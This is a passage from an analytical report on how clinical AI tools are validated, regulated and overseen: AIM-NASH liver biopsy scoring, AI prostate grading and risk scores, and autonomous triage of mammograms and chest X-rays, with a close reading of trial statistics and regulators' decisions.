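Here $s_{ip}$ is the score that pathologist $p$ is expected to give slide $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the part that depends on the tissue, and $b_p$ is that pathologist's tendency to score high or low. If one of the ten pathologists rates ballooning half a grade higher than the others do on comparable slides, the model learns a $b_p$ of about 0.5 for that person. In use, the software drops $b_p$ and reports only the tissue part. The EMA opinion calls this the "unbiased estimate", but it is unbiased only relative to the ten pathologists, because any habit they all share stays in the score.

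The pathologist sees the four scores beside the slide, with coloured overlays that show where the first networks found each feature. To test the overlays, PathAI had three pathologists judge 160 small squares of tissue per feature. The lower end of the confidence interval for the overlays' success rate at finding each feature had to exceed 85%. The ballooning overlays missed this target, with a success rate of 87% and an interval that started at 83%. The pathologists also disagreed with each other, finding ballooned cells in 69%, 58% and 44% of the squares. The EMA accepted the overlays anyway, partly because a pathologist also reads the slide.

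Overlays help a pathologist find features in the tissue, but they only partly explain the score. They show which cells the first stage labelled as ballooned, but not why the second stage converted those cells into a score of 2 instead of 1. In the main study, pathologists rated the overlays useful or very useful 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the feature, and were neutral about as often.

### What a pathologist can reject

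Pathologists accept or reject each AI score, but the procedure gives them much less than full control. They can reject an AI score only if their own score differs from it by two points. A one-point difference counts as agreement, and the AI score stands.

After a rejection, a second pathologist independently reviews the disputed score. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which the first pathologist's score becomes final if the second agrees with it. Otherwise, the two discuss the case. The EMA opinion adds that if they still can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

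In the main study, pathologists disagreed with the AI by one point on 15% to 22% of biopsies, depending on the feature. Two-point disagreements ranged from 0.27% for fat to 1.83% for fibrosis, or about 4 to 26 biopsies out of more than 1,400. The procedure therefore let pathologists act on their disagreement in fewer than 2% of biopsies for any feature.

As with fibrosis, one point on the other features can decide whether a patient counts as a treatment success. A common goal is "NASH resolution", which requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1. If the AI scores ballooning 0 after treatment but the pathologist sees a few ballooned cells, which would be a 1, the pathologist can't reject the AI's score, and the patient counts as a success if the other conditions are met. Ballooning has only three grades, so a pathologist can reject the score only when one of them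 finds no ballooned cells and the other finds many.

Individual pathologists are inconsistent on one-point distinctions, and if each could adjust the AI score by a point, the inconsistency would return. The EMA opinion gives this as the reason for the two-point threshold. The argument is serious, and it works if the AI score is more accurate than the individual pathologist's, which the validation studies can partly test.

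### The validation results

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Two panels set the reference standard. Each had two liver pathologists and a third who arbitrated without knowing what the first two had disagreed about. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies by hand, with at least three readings per biopsy, and six scored them with AI. PathAI measured each method's agreement with the panels, using linear weighted kappa and a non-inferiority margin of 0.1.

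| Feature | Pathologist alone | AI alone | Pathologist with AI | Gain from adding AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

Pathologists with AI were non-inferior on fat and fibrosis and superior on inflammation and ballooning. They also agreed more closely with the panels on the combinations that trials use. Kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.63 for a common entry requirement (an activity score of at least 4 with at least 1 point for each feature) and from 0.37 to 0.53 for NASH resolution.

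The two middle columns, for the AI and for "pathologist with AI", are almost identical. Adding a pathologist to the AI raised kappa by 0.017 for fibrosis and by 0.003 or less for everything else. One would expect such small differences when pathologists can change so few scores. Pathologists may still be valuable in ways that kappa on these four scores doesn't measure, such as spotting an unusable sample or a second disease.

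When several pathologists in the study scored the same 79 biopsies with AI, they agreed on inflammation mainly because they had all accepted the same AI score. Their kappa with one another was 1, compared with −0.05 to 0.47 between pairs of pathologists scoring by hand. Such consistency is useful in a trial, but it isn't evidence that several experts independently reached the same conclusion.

The AI's advantage on inflammation is also less certain than it looks in the table. In an earlier study of 607 biopsies, the AI alone had a kappa of 0.41 with the panels and the pathologists had 0.40. In the main study, the AI had 0.42 and the pathologists 0.30. The AI did about equally well both times, and its advantage in the main study came from the pathologists doing worse. When the EMA asked about this, PathAI answered that the second set of biopsies was larger and more representative, and that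 the AI's agreement on fibrosis had risen between the studies while the pathologists' had not. That answer doesn't explain the drop on inflammation, though the EMA considered the matter settled. The advantage on ballooning is more convincing, because it was about the same size in both studies (0.17 and 0.15).

PathAI defended the margin of 0.1 because it is half the width of the bands researchers use to label kappas "moderate" or "strong", and because it is similar to the spread between pairs of PathAI's own pathologists. The margin is generous for inflammation, where a tool could score a third lower than the pathologists' 0.30 and still be within it. The AI didn't need that allowance for inflammation. It came closest to the limit on fat in the earlier study, where it trailed the pathologists by 0.045 and the lower end of the interval was −0.095.

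### One pathologist in place of a panel

These comparisons are between the AI and individual pathologists. In trials, however, AIM-NASH with one pathologist replaces a panel of three, and a panel is usually more reliable than any one member. The EMA raised this point and said the comparison with individuals was less relevant.

PathAI responded by combining the manual scores into a second panel and measuring how well that panel agreed with the reference panel. A pathologist using AI would then have to agree with the reference panel about as well as the second panel did.

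| Feature | Second panel | Pathologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Ballooning | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The EMA opinion says that all four features met the non-inferiority criterion, which it describes here as a kappa within 0.1, and calls the result reassuring overall. That is fair for inflammation and ballooning but rather generous for fat and fibrosis. Pulaski and colleagues give the fibrosis difference as −0.09, although the two kappas they report are 0.07 apart. In the main comparison, the intervals for fat and fibrosis extended about 0.03 below the estimate. With an interval of that size, the lower end would be at the margin for fat and at or beyond it for fibrosis, so a strict test might well have failed on both.

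One pathologist with AI can therefore probably replace a panel for the two features that pathologists grade least reliably. The evidence is weaker for fibrosis, which Pulaski and colleagues describe as an influential predictor of long-term outcomes. The two-point rule is also hardest to defend for fibrosis, because the AI's scores were no closer to the panels' scores than an individual pathologist's were.

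Pathologists using AI correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the other patients. Trials often recruit patients at these stages, so trials using AI scoring would admit some people whom a panel would have turned away.

The change in authority is clearest in small disagreements. When the first two pathologists on a human panel differ by one point, the case goes to an arbitrator, but when a pathologist differs from AIM-NASH by one point, the AI score stands. Although the AI is officially an aid, its score carries more weight than either of the first two pathologists' scores did on the panel.

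PathAI also rescored several finished trials with the AI alone, and some results changed:

- **Pegbelfermin.** The difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant with AI scores but not with the original pathologist's.
- **Resmetirom, phase 2.** The drug worked by either method, but the size of the response differed. The AI counted 41% of treated patients and 19% of the placebo group as improved by at least two points on the activity score, compared with 56% and 26% for the central pathologist.
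- **Semaglutide without cirrhosis.** AI scores showed a clearer increase in benefit with dose, but a smaller benefit at the lower doses.

The EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions, which is evidence against a systematic bias in favour of drugs but doesn't show which scores were right. When a trial's result becomes significant after rescoring, the AI may have removed noise that was hiding a real effect, or its errors may have happened to favour the drug.

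Patient outcomes would be better evidence. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, which describes the tool's development, reports that the tool's continuous scores predicted how long patients went without their disease progressing, strongly for those with stage 3 fibrosis and also for those with stage 4. This is encouraging, but continuous scores are finer than the whole-number grades that pathologists accept or reject in a trial, and the abstract compares the tool with pathologists on agreement about grades, not on predicting outcomes.

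### What the regulators accepted

The EMA's committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025. The FDA (2025), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool on 8 December 2025. Qualification means that a regulator accepts a method for a stated purpose, so drug companies can use it without each proving that it works.

Regulators accept the tool for a specific "context of use", which defines its task, setting and human role. In the European version, AIM-NASH helps "a single central pathologist" enroll patients in phase 2 and 3 trials and measure outcomes. The EMA suggested this wording in its written questions to PathAI, and asked the company to define "pathologist". The FDA says that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". The EMA found superiority on two features, but the FDA says only that AI-assisted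 scores and individual pathologists' scores compared similarly with expert consensus.

Both regulators thus keep the pathologist responsible, but in the workflow PathAI tested, pathologists are responsible for more than they can control. A pathologist who thinks the fibrosis is stage 2 must sign off on the AI's stage 3. In a drug trial, the main risk is a wrong conclusion about the drug, although enrollment scores also decide who gets access to it. The same arrangement would be harder to accept in a clinic, where the score could decide a patient's treatment.

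The EMA also noted that a single trial uses two methods of measurement, because the AI scores most slides and humans score the rejected ones. The agency advises drug companies to check whether the drug's apparent effect depends on which method they use for the rejected slides.

Neither qualification covers diagnosing patients in a clinic. Pulaski and colleagues note that such use could require more training or validation, because clinic patients may differ from trial patients. The main study provides little evidence about how the AI grades nearly healthy livers, since only 0.9% of its biopsies had no fibrosis and 0.8% had no inflammation. All the validation data also came from the United States, and the EMA recommended including pathologists from elsewhere in any further studies.

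Limiting the AI to one scanner model, the Aperio AT2, as Europe does, doesn't remove all variation. When one laboratory scanned the same slides on three different days, the AI gave the same scores 93% to 96% of the time. When three laboratories scanned them on the same model of scanner, agreement was 85% to 91%, and only agreement on ballooning was clearly above the 85% target. An inflammation score had about a 15% chance of changing when a different laboratory scanned the slide. Pathologists were far less consistent, agreeing with one another on inflammation only 45% of the time.

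Finally, the model is locked, so it doesn't learn from new cases. The EMA opinion applies only to the current version. The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company that used AIM-NASH must document every later change to the software when it applies for approval of the drug, and a major change might mean starting again. A locked model's performance can still decline as patients, scanners and laboratory procedures change. According to the EMA opinion, nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to manage this decline.

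### AISight Dx is a viewer

PathAI makes both AIM-NASH and AISight, the software pathologists use to view scanned slides. The two are easy to confuse because trial pathologists see AIM-NASH scores inside a version of AISight.

The EMA opinion treats on-screen reading and AI scoring separately. To test the trial version of AISight, PathAI had three pathologists read 159 biopsies without AI scores, both on screen and under a microscope. They agreed with a microscope-based reference on whether the patient had NASH 74.3% of the time on screen and 74.5% under the microscope. This shows that pathologists can read biopsies about as well on screen as under a microscope.

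AISight Dx is the version for hospitals and diagnostic laboratories. The FDA cleared it in 2025 for "primary diagnosis", which means that a pathologist may use the scanned image, instead of the glass slide, to make the original diagnosis. The clearance covers storing, managing and displaying images. An algorithm used alongside it needs its own authorization for clinical use. *Digital Pathology Tailored for Assessment of Liver Biopsies* describes AISight as an image management system and Liver Explore, an algorithm that analyses liver slides on it, as a research-only tool. A laboratory could therefore use a cleared viewer to diagnose patients but not be allowed to use the AI result shown beside the image for diagnosis.

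### Gleason grades that a pathologist can check

AI Gleason graders resemble the liver tool in how they reach a grade. They mark areas of a prostate biopsy as pattern 3, 4 or 5 and combine these into a grade. The Gleason rules are based on the visible shape of glands, so a pathologist can check the result. If the software marks a group of glands as pattern 4, the pathologist can zoom in and see whether they are fused or poorly formed. Two people may still disagree about a borderline gland, but both know they are disagreeing about its shape.

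The Swedish and Iraqi Kurdish studies described earlier tested AI alone and found that it agreed with pathologists about as well as pathologists agreed with one another. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2021) had fourteen readers grade 160 biopsies with and without AI. The readers' agreement with an expert reference rose from a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80 without AI to 0.87 with it. As a group, the readers using AI also did better than the AI alone.

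This last result differs from the liver study, where pathologists added almost nothing to the AI's agreement with the panels. The comparison is loose because the studies involve different diseases and statistics. But the prostate readers could change any grade, so they could correct small errors or introduce new ones, and a two-point rule like the liver tool's would have prevented both.

US authorization has been narrower than the research. The FDA authorized Paige Prostate in 2021 to point out areas that may contain cancer, and in 2025 it cleared Ibex Prostate Detect for a similar purpose. Both help pathologists avoid missing a cancer, but neither is authorized to assign a Gleason grade.

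### Risk scores that nobody can check by eye

ArteraAI Prostate uses the same kind of slide to estimate a man's long-term risk from prostate cancer. It combines the scanned biopsy with clinical information, such as his age and his level of PSA (a protein in the blood that often rises with prostate cancer). The FDA authorized it in 2025 for men whose cancer has not spread to distant parts of the body.

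Developers have trained some models on what happened to patients. In *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning on randomized phase III clinical trials*, Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022) used slides and records from 5,654 men in five randomized trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. Their models predicted outcomes such as distant spread and death from prostate cancer 9% to 15% better, in relative terms, than the standard risk groups did. Because such a model is trained to predict outcomes, it can find patterns that the Gleason rules ignore and need not reproduce a grading panel's mistakes.

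The drawback is that a pathologist cannot check the answer for one patient. Suppose the software estimates that a man has a 10% risk of his cancer spreading within ten years. The pathologist can confirm that the slide is his, that it contains cancer and that his PSA is entered correctly, but has no rule for deciding whether the shape of his glands means 10% or 20%. Waiting ten years wouldn't show whether the estimate was right, because a man with a 10% risk may or may not develop metastases. The estimates can only be tested on a group. If they are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 men given a 10% risk should have their cancer spread within ten years.

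Predicting who benefits from a treatment is harder still, and a randomized trial is a good way to test such predictions. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, applied a related model to 1,594 men who had received radiotherapy with or without short-term hormone therapy. The model classified 34% of them as likely to benefit. Hormone therapy reduced the rate of distant spread by about two thirds in that group and made no clear difference in the rest. Because the trial assigned hormone therapy at random, this contrast is strong evidence that the model can identify men who benefit more. But the trial recruited patients between 1994 and 2001, and radiotherapy has changed since then, so the size of the benefit may be different today.

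A pathologist who disagrees with a Gleason grade can point to the glands and argue, but a doctor who distrusts an ArteraAI score can only decide how much weight to give it. This matters most when the two results conflict, for example when a man in grade group 2 has a low AI risk score and would prefer surveillance to surgery. The pathologist can defend the grade but can't say what the software got wrong, and the urologist has to choose between the grade, which someone can explain, and the score, which may better predict the patient's outcome.

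## Can AI decide which scans no radiologist reads?

A pathologist using AIM-NASH looks at every slide, but in breast screening, some researchers and companies want AI to clear some of the mammograms without a doctor looking at them. This appeals to them because nearly all mammograms are normal, and in a double-reading programme two people examine every one. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, estimates that around 97% are normal.

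### From a score to a number of readers

The software gives each examination a suspicion score. Vara's product scores each image, includes earlier mammograms if the service has them, and combines everything into one number between 0 and 1. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara puts each examination in a category from 1 to 10. The screening programme then sets a threshold. For example, examinations above it might get two readers, and those below it one or none.

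*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* shows how much depends on the threshold. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* lists the scores, from 1 to 10, that an AI system gave to 13,896 past examinations, 1,254 of them from women with breast cancer. Adding up its figures gives the results of clearing everything up to a given score:

| Scores cleared | Women without cancer cleared | Cancers found at screening that AI would clear (of 949) | Interval cancers that AI would clear (of 305) |
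|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 41% | 6 | 47 |
| 1–5 | 58% | 15 | 74 |
| 1–7 | 73% | 26 | 109 |
| 1–9 | 91% | 69 | 183 |

If AI cleared every scan scoring 1 to 7, radiologists would not have to read the scans of almost three quarters of the healthy women, but 26 of the cancers they had found, under 3%, would be missed. Lowering the threshold to 5 would keep 11 of those 26 from being missed, but radiologists would have to read the scans of another 15% of the healthy women. No property of the software determines which threshold is better.

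The interval cancers are harder to interpret. The radiologists had missed them too, so leaving those mammograms unread would have been no worse for these cases than the reading that took place. Some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time, but a better reading would catch others, and over a third of the interval cancers had scores of 7 or below.

### Two radiologists and an AI tag

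Of the three main studies, PRAIM gave AI the least authority, because two radiologists still read every mammogram. The study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 and analysed data from 461,818 of them. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations, 56.7% of the total, as normal in the worklist. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious 1.5% normal, the software's "safety net" showed an alert and outlined the suspicious area. Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer.

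With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

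These rates are estimates from a statistical model, and the raw counts look quite different. PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and the worklist already showed them which ones had the normal tag. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the AI viewer lacked a convenient zoom function. As a result, the group without AI had more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis plan to give most weight to examinations that a given team of readers was about equally likely to read with or without AI.

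Before the weighting, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Recall was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, so the AI group recalled 16% more women, rather than 2.5% fewer as it did after weighting. The weighting was a sensible correction, and the detection result held up under other methods. The researchers also ran a placebo test, a comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test cannot rule out a bias more than half the size of the main result. Vara funded the study, as MedTech Dive points out, and Stefan Bunk is the company's co-founder.

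In PRAIM, radiologists read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues later simulated leaving some unread by treating every examination tagged normal as cleared. In the simulation, detection was still 16.7% higher and recall 15% lower than in the group without AI, and the number of readings fell by 56.7%. Reading time would fall by less, because radiologists already spent less time on the tagged examinations, averaging 39 seconds against 67 for the others. At those speeds, the tagged examinations took up roughly 46% of reading time in the AI group.

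The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as they did before, which is unlikely. With the easy cases removed, the proportion of cancers would more than double, and radiologists might well become more suspicious or more tired.

### One radiologist instead of two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, which Transpara scored 9 or lower, went to one radiologist, and high-risk ones went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious spots.

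MASAI is the strongest of the three studies because the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Since at least one radiologist still read every woman's scans, this design could have cut readings by at most 50%.

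The trial's main outcome was interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the results:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not establish that AI cut interval cancers. The ratio of 1.55 to 1.76 is 0.88, but its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. To show a fall, the whole interval would have to be below 1. Many reports, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), still presented the ratio as a finding that AI cut interval cancers by 12%.

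The trial did show non-inferiority. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20% in the interval cancer rate, a ratio of 1.20, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just below that limit. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear about four times in ten (P = 0.41).

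The higher sensitivity is statistically firmer (P = 0.031), but sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success. The rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and about 260 without. That is nearly 80 more, yet only about 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have harmed anyone. If AI support had found the same 340 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

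Some differences in the interval cancers are encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). Finding more cancers early probably does some good. Still, MASAI tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience.

MASAI is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist if the first has AI support. It doesn't show whether a programme should also drop the first, because that radiologist could still catch a cancer in an examination with a low score.

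### No radiologist

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested letting AI decide which scans no radiologist reads. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a paired design, in which researchers applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. One was ordinary double reading without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared every examination with a score of 1 to 7, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Because every woman's scan also received the standard reading, no woman in the trial depended on the AI clearance.

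| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Under the AI strategy, workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15.2%. Recall rose by 14.8%, far over the preset margin of 5%, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test on that outcome. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, incorrectly wrote that recall achieved non-inferiority. The abstract on the site of France's Institut national du cancer, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), describes it as "not noninferior". About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

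The two strategies together found 252 cancers, including 54 found only by the AI strategy and 24 found only by standard reading. Of those 24, AI had cleared 11 without a radiologist reading the scans, and radiologists using AI had read the other 13 and missed them. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with its product to 54 missed without it. Counting every cancer the AI strategy missed makes the comparison 24 to 54, which still clearly favours the AI strategy.

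But radiologists found all 54 extra cancers in examinations they read with AI support, while the 11 missed cancers were in examinations cleared unread. A programme could adopt the AI support, have radiologists read everything, and probably find some of those 11 as well. The main argument for clearing examinations unread is that it saved radiologists 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer missed. That may be worthwhile if a service is so short of radiologists that women wait months for a result, but otherwise the case is much weaker.

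The unread cancers were also split unevenly between the two types of imaging. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices, although more of the women had ordinary digital mammography. Based on the workload figures, AI must have cleared about 10,800 mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations, or roughly 2 known cancers per 10,000 cleared mammograms and 10 per 10,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations. The AI strategy also showed no clear gain in detection with tomosynthesis. Eleven cases are too few to establish a precise ratio, but the difference is a reason to test the two types of imaging separately.

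A paired trial cannot measure how letting AI clear scans affects interval cancers. Standard reading found the cancers in the 11 women whom AI had cleared, so nobody knows when those cancers would otherwise have been found or how much they would have grown by then.

### The first certificate for breast screening

Vara announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received European certification for autonomous triage in breast screening. *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a company statement published by VI Partners, one of its investors, describes the certificate as the first of its kind in the world. The certificate allows the software to report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist and requires at least one radiologist to read every other examination. Under this wording, a programme could also drop the second reader from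 those other examinations, which is a larger change than the headline suggests. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains that the certificate applies to organised screening and excludes women who come in with symptoms.

Vara credits the certificate to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets each site's operating point, the threshold below which AI clears an examination. It also tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these goes outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to having radiologists read every examination. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares it to an autopilot that gives control back to the pilot. Neither his post nor the press release gives the limits or the system's reaction time.

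This is system-level monitoring, which tracks the AI's overall performance instead of having a doctor check each patient. It should work well for abrupt faults. If a hospital installs a new X-ray machine and the share of examinations tagged normal jumps from 57% to 75% overnight, a computer can detect that within a day.

A slow rise in missed cancers is much harder to spot, because nobody reads the examinations in which they occur. In PRAIM, a typical site screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. Across the whole study, radiologists found 45 cancers in the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or about one every five months at a single site. If AI began missing twice as many, the site's monthly total would hardly change. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, perhaps a year or two later. A programme could shorten the delay by having radiologists read a random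 sample of cleared examinations, but at these rates the sample would have to be very large, which would reduce the work saved.

Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for its certificate. The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, while the certificate is for autonomous triage. The study kept both radiologists because it ran inside the German screening programme, whose binding guideline requires two independent readings. Its evidence for autonomous triage is therefore the simulation and the 45 cancers that radiologists found among tagged examinations. AITIC tested an arrangement much closer to the certified one, but with software from a competitor, ScreenPoint, which states in a disclaimer that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers unread examinations.

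Programmes across Europe can now buy autonomous triage, though national guidelines decide whether they may use it. Muff wrote on the day of the announcement that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow". In the meantime, Vara is offering ATMON to all its customers, including those who keep a radiologist on every case. ATMON could be the more useful product for now. Vara claims that over half of the German screening programme already runs on its software, which would give ATMON a large base to start from.

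### Four years of autonomous chest X-rays

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist, received its European CE mark in March 2022. It reports an X-ray as normal if it is highly confident that there is no abnormality, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends that hospitals introduce it in stages. They first run the software on old X-rays to see how many it could clear, then have it write preliminary reports that staff check, and only then let it report alone.

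ChestLink clears a much smaller share of scans than the mammography systems. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), it cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. A chest X-ray can show many diseases, and most of these patients had something abnormal. Screening mammography looks mainly for one disease in a mostly healthy population.

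The Danish results also show why sensitivity alone is a poor guide to whether examinations can safely go unread. ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1%, so it missed about ten of the roughly 1,100 patients with abnormal X-rays. But it cleared only around 130 X-rays, and roughly one in 13 of those was abnormal. Most of the missed abnormalities must have been minor. Louis Plesner, who led the research, said in a news release quoted by AuntMinnie that his group could not find one X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake.

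In a larger British study of 82,761 X-rays, ChestLink cleared 9,821 of the 37,048 that clinicians had reported as normal, according to AuntMinnie's preview, *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal. The researchers considered 15 of these disagreements clinically significant, or about 15 per 10,000 cleared X-rays. The study judged ChestLink against the clinicians' reports, so some of the 15 may have been the clinicians' mistakes, and it did not count any disease that both missed.

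These were tests on X-rays that doctors had already reported. There is less evidence from hospitals where radiologists stopped reading some scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers, a healthy group well suited to the software. At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, a trial on about 20,000 X-rays found that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%, according to a case study by Oxipit. ChestLink was also certified, but the hospital kept doctors checking the results because it understood Dutch and European law to require that.

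### "Wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000"

In the United States, some hospital executives want to go faster. At a panel in New York on 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs the city's public hospitals, proposed that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said his hospitals already used AI for breast screening. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* quotes him as saying that when the AI result is negative for a woman who is not at high risk, "it's wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000". He added that this was better than human beings.

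The number sounds overwhelming mainly because breast cancer is rare among women at screening. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer that screening could find, close to the rate in PRAIM. Someone who called every mammogram normal without looking would be right 99.4% of the time. It is therefore more useful to compare the 3 with 60 than with 10,000.

| Who gets cleared | Women cleared | Cancers missed, of 60 | Errors per 10,000 cleared |
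|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without looking | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 6,000 women at random | 6,000 | 36 | 60 |
| 6,000 women by AI, at Lubarsky's rate | 6,000 | about 2 | 3 |

On these assumptions, the claim holds up fairly well. AI would miss about 2 of the 60 cancers, and the other 58 would be among the 4,000 women whose mammograms radiologists still read. Missing about 2 is also plausible, since radiologists in PRAIM found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 examinations with a normal tag, and the rate in AITIC was 5.5 per 10,000 cleared.

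However, all of this depends on what counts as a wrong result. The PRAIM and AITIC figures include only cancers that radiologists noticed at the time, so they omit any that AI and both radiologists missed. The Norwegian scores allow a rough estimate of the difference. Among 10,000 women, suppose radiologists find 60 cancers at screening and another 18 emerge as interval cancers, about the rate under standard reading in MASAI. If AI cleared scores 1 to 7, it would clear about 7,300 women, including 1 or 2 of the 60 with cancers found at screening and 6 of the 18 with interval cancers. That is about 2 errors per 10,000 cleared women if only cancers found at screening count, and about 11 if interval cancers count too. The estimate mixes data from different countries, so only the size of the gap means much, but it is large enough to change how the claim sounds.

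The same problem undermines the comparison with humans. In MASAI's standard group, where two radiologists read each scan, about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 women emerged over up to two years of follow-up. That is six times Lubarsky's figure of 3, but he did not give the follow-up period, software or threshold behind it. If his 3 counts only the cancers doctors saw on the day, the two numbers measure different things.

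He also left out how many women get a negative result. An AI system that cleared only 100 of the 10,000 women could easily have an error rate below 3 in 10,000, but it would save almost no work. One that cleared 9,000 at his rate would miss about 3 cancers and save a lot of work. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the remaining women AI would flag unnecessarily, and the AI strategy in AITIC failed on that outcome.

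Finally, the error rate holds only for groups in which cancer is about as common. At a clinic for women with lumps, 1,000 of 10,000 patients might have cancer. If AI again missed 3% of the cancers and cleared about 60% of the healthy women, it would miss 30 cancers and clear about 5,400 healthy women. It would then be wrong about 55 times per 10,000 women cleared, even though the software was no worse. Lubarsky's claim therefore depends on his restriction to women who are not at high risk, and a hospital that dropped this restriction to save more money could not expect the same error rate.

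## Does a doctor who reviews an AI result correct its errors?

Under case-level review, a doctor checks the AI result for each patient, so safety depends on the doctor noticing when the AI is wrong. In theory, the doctor and the software make different mistakes and catch each other's. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on this. Doctors sometimes accept wrong AI results, and they also make poor use of correct ones.

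### Accepting a wrong grade

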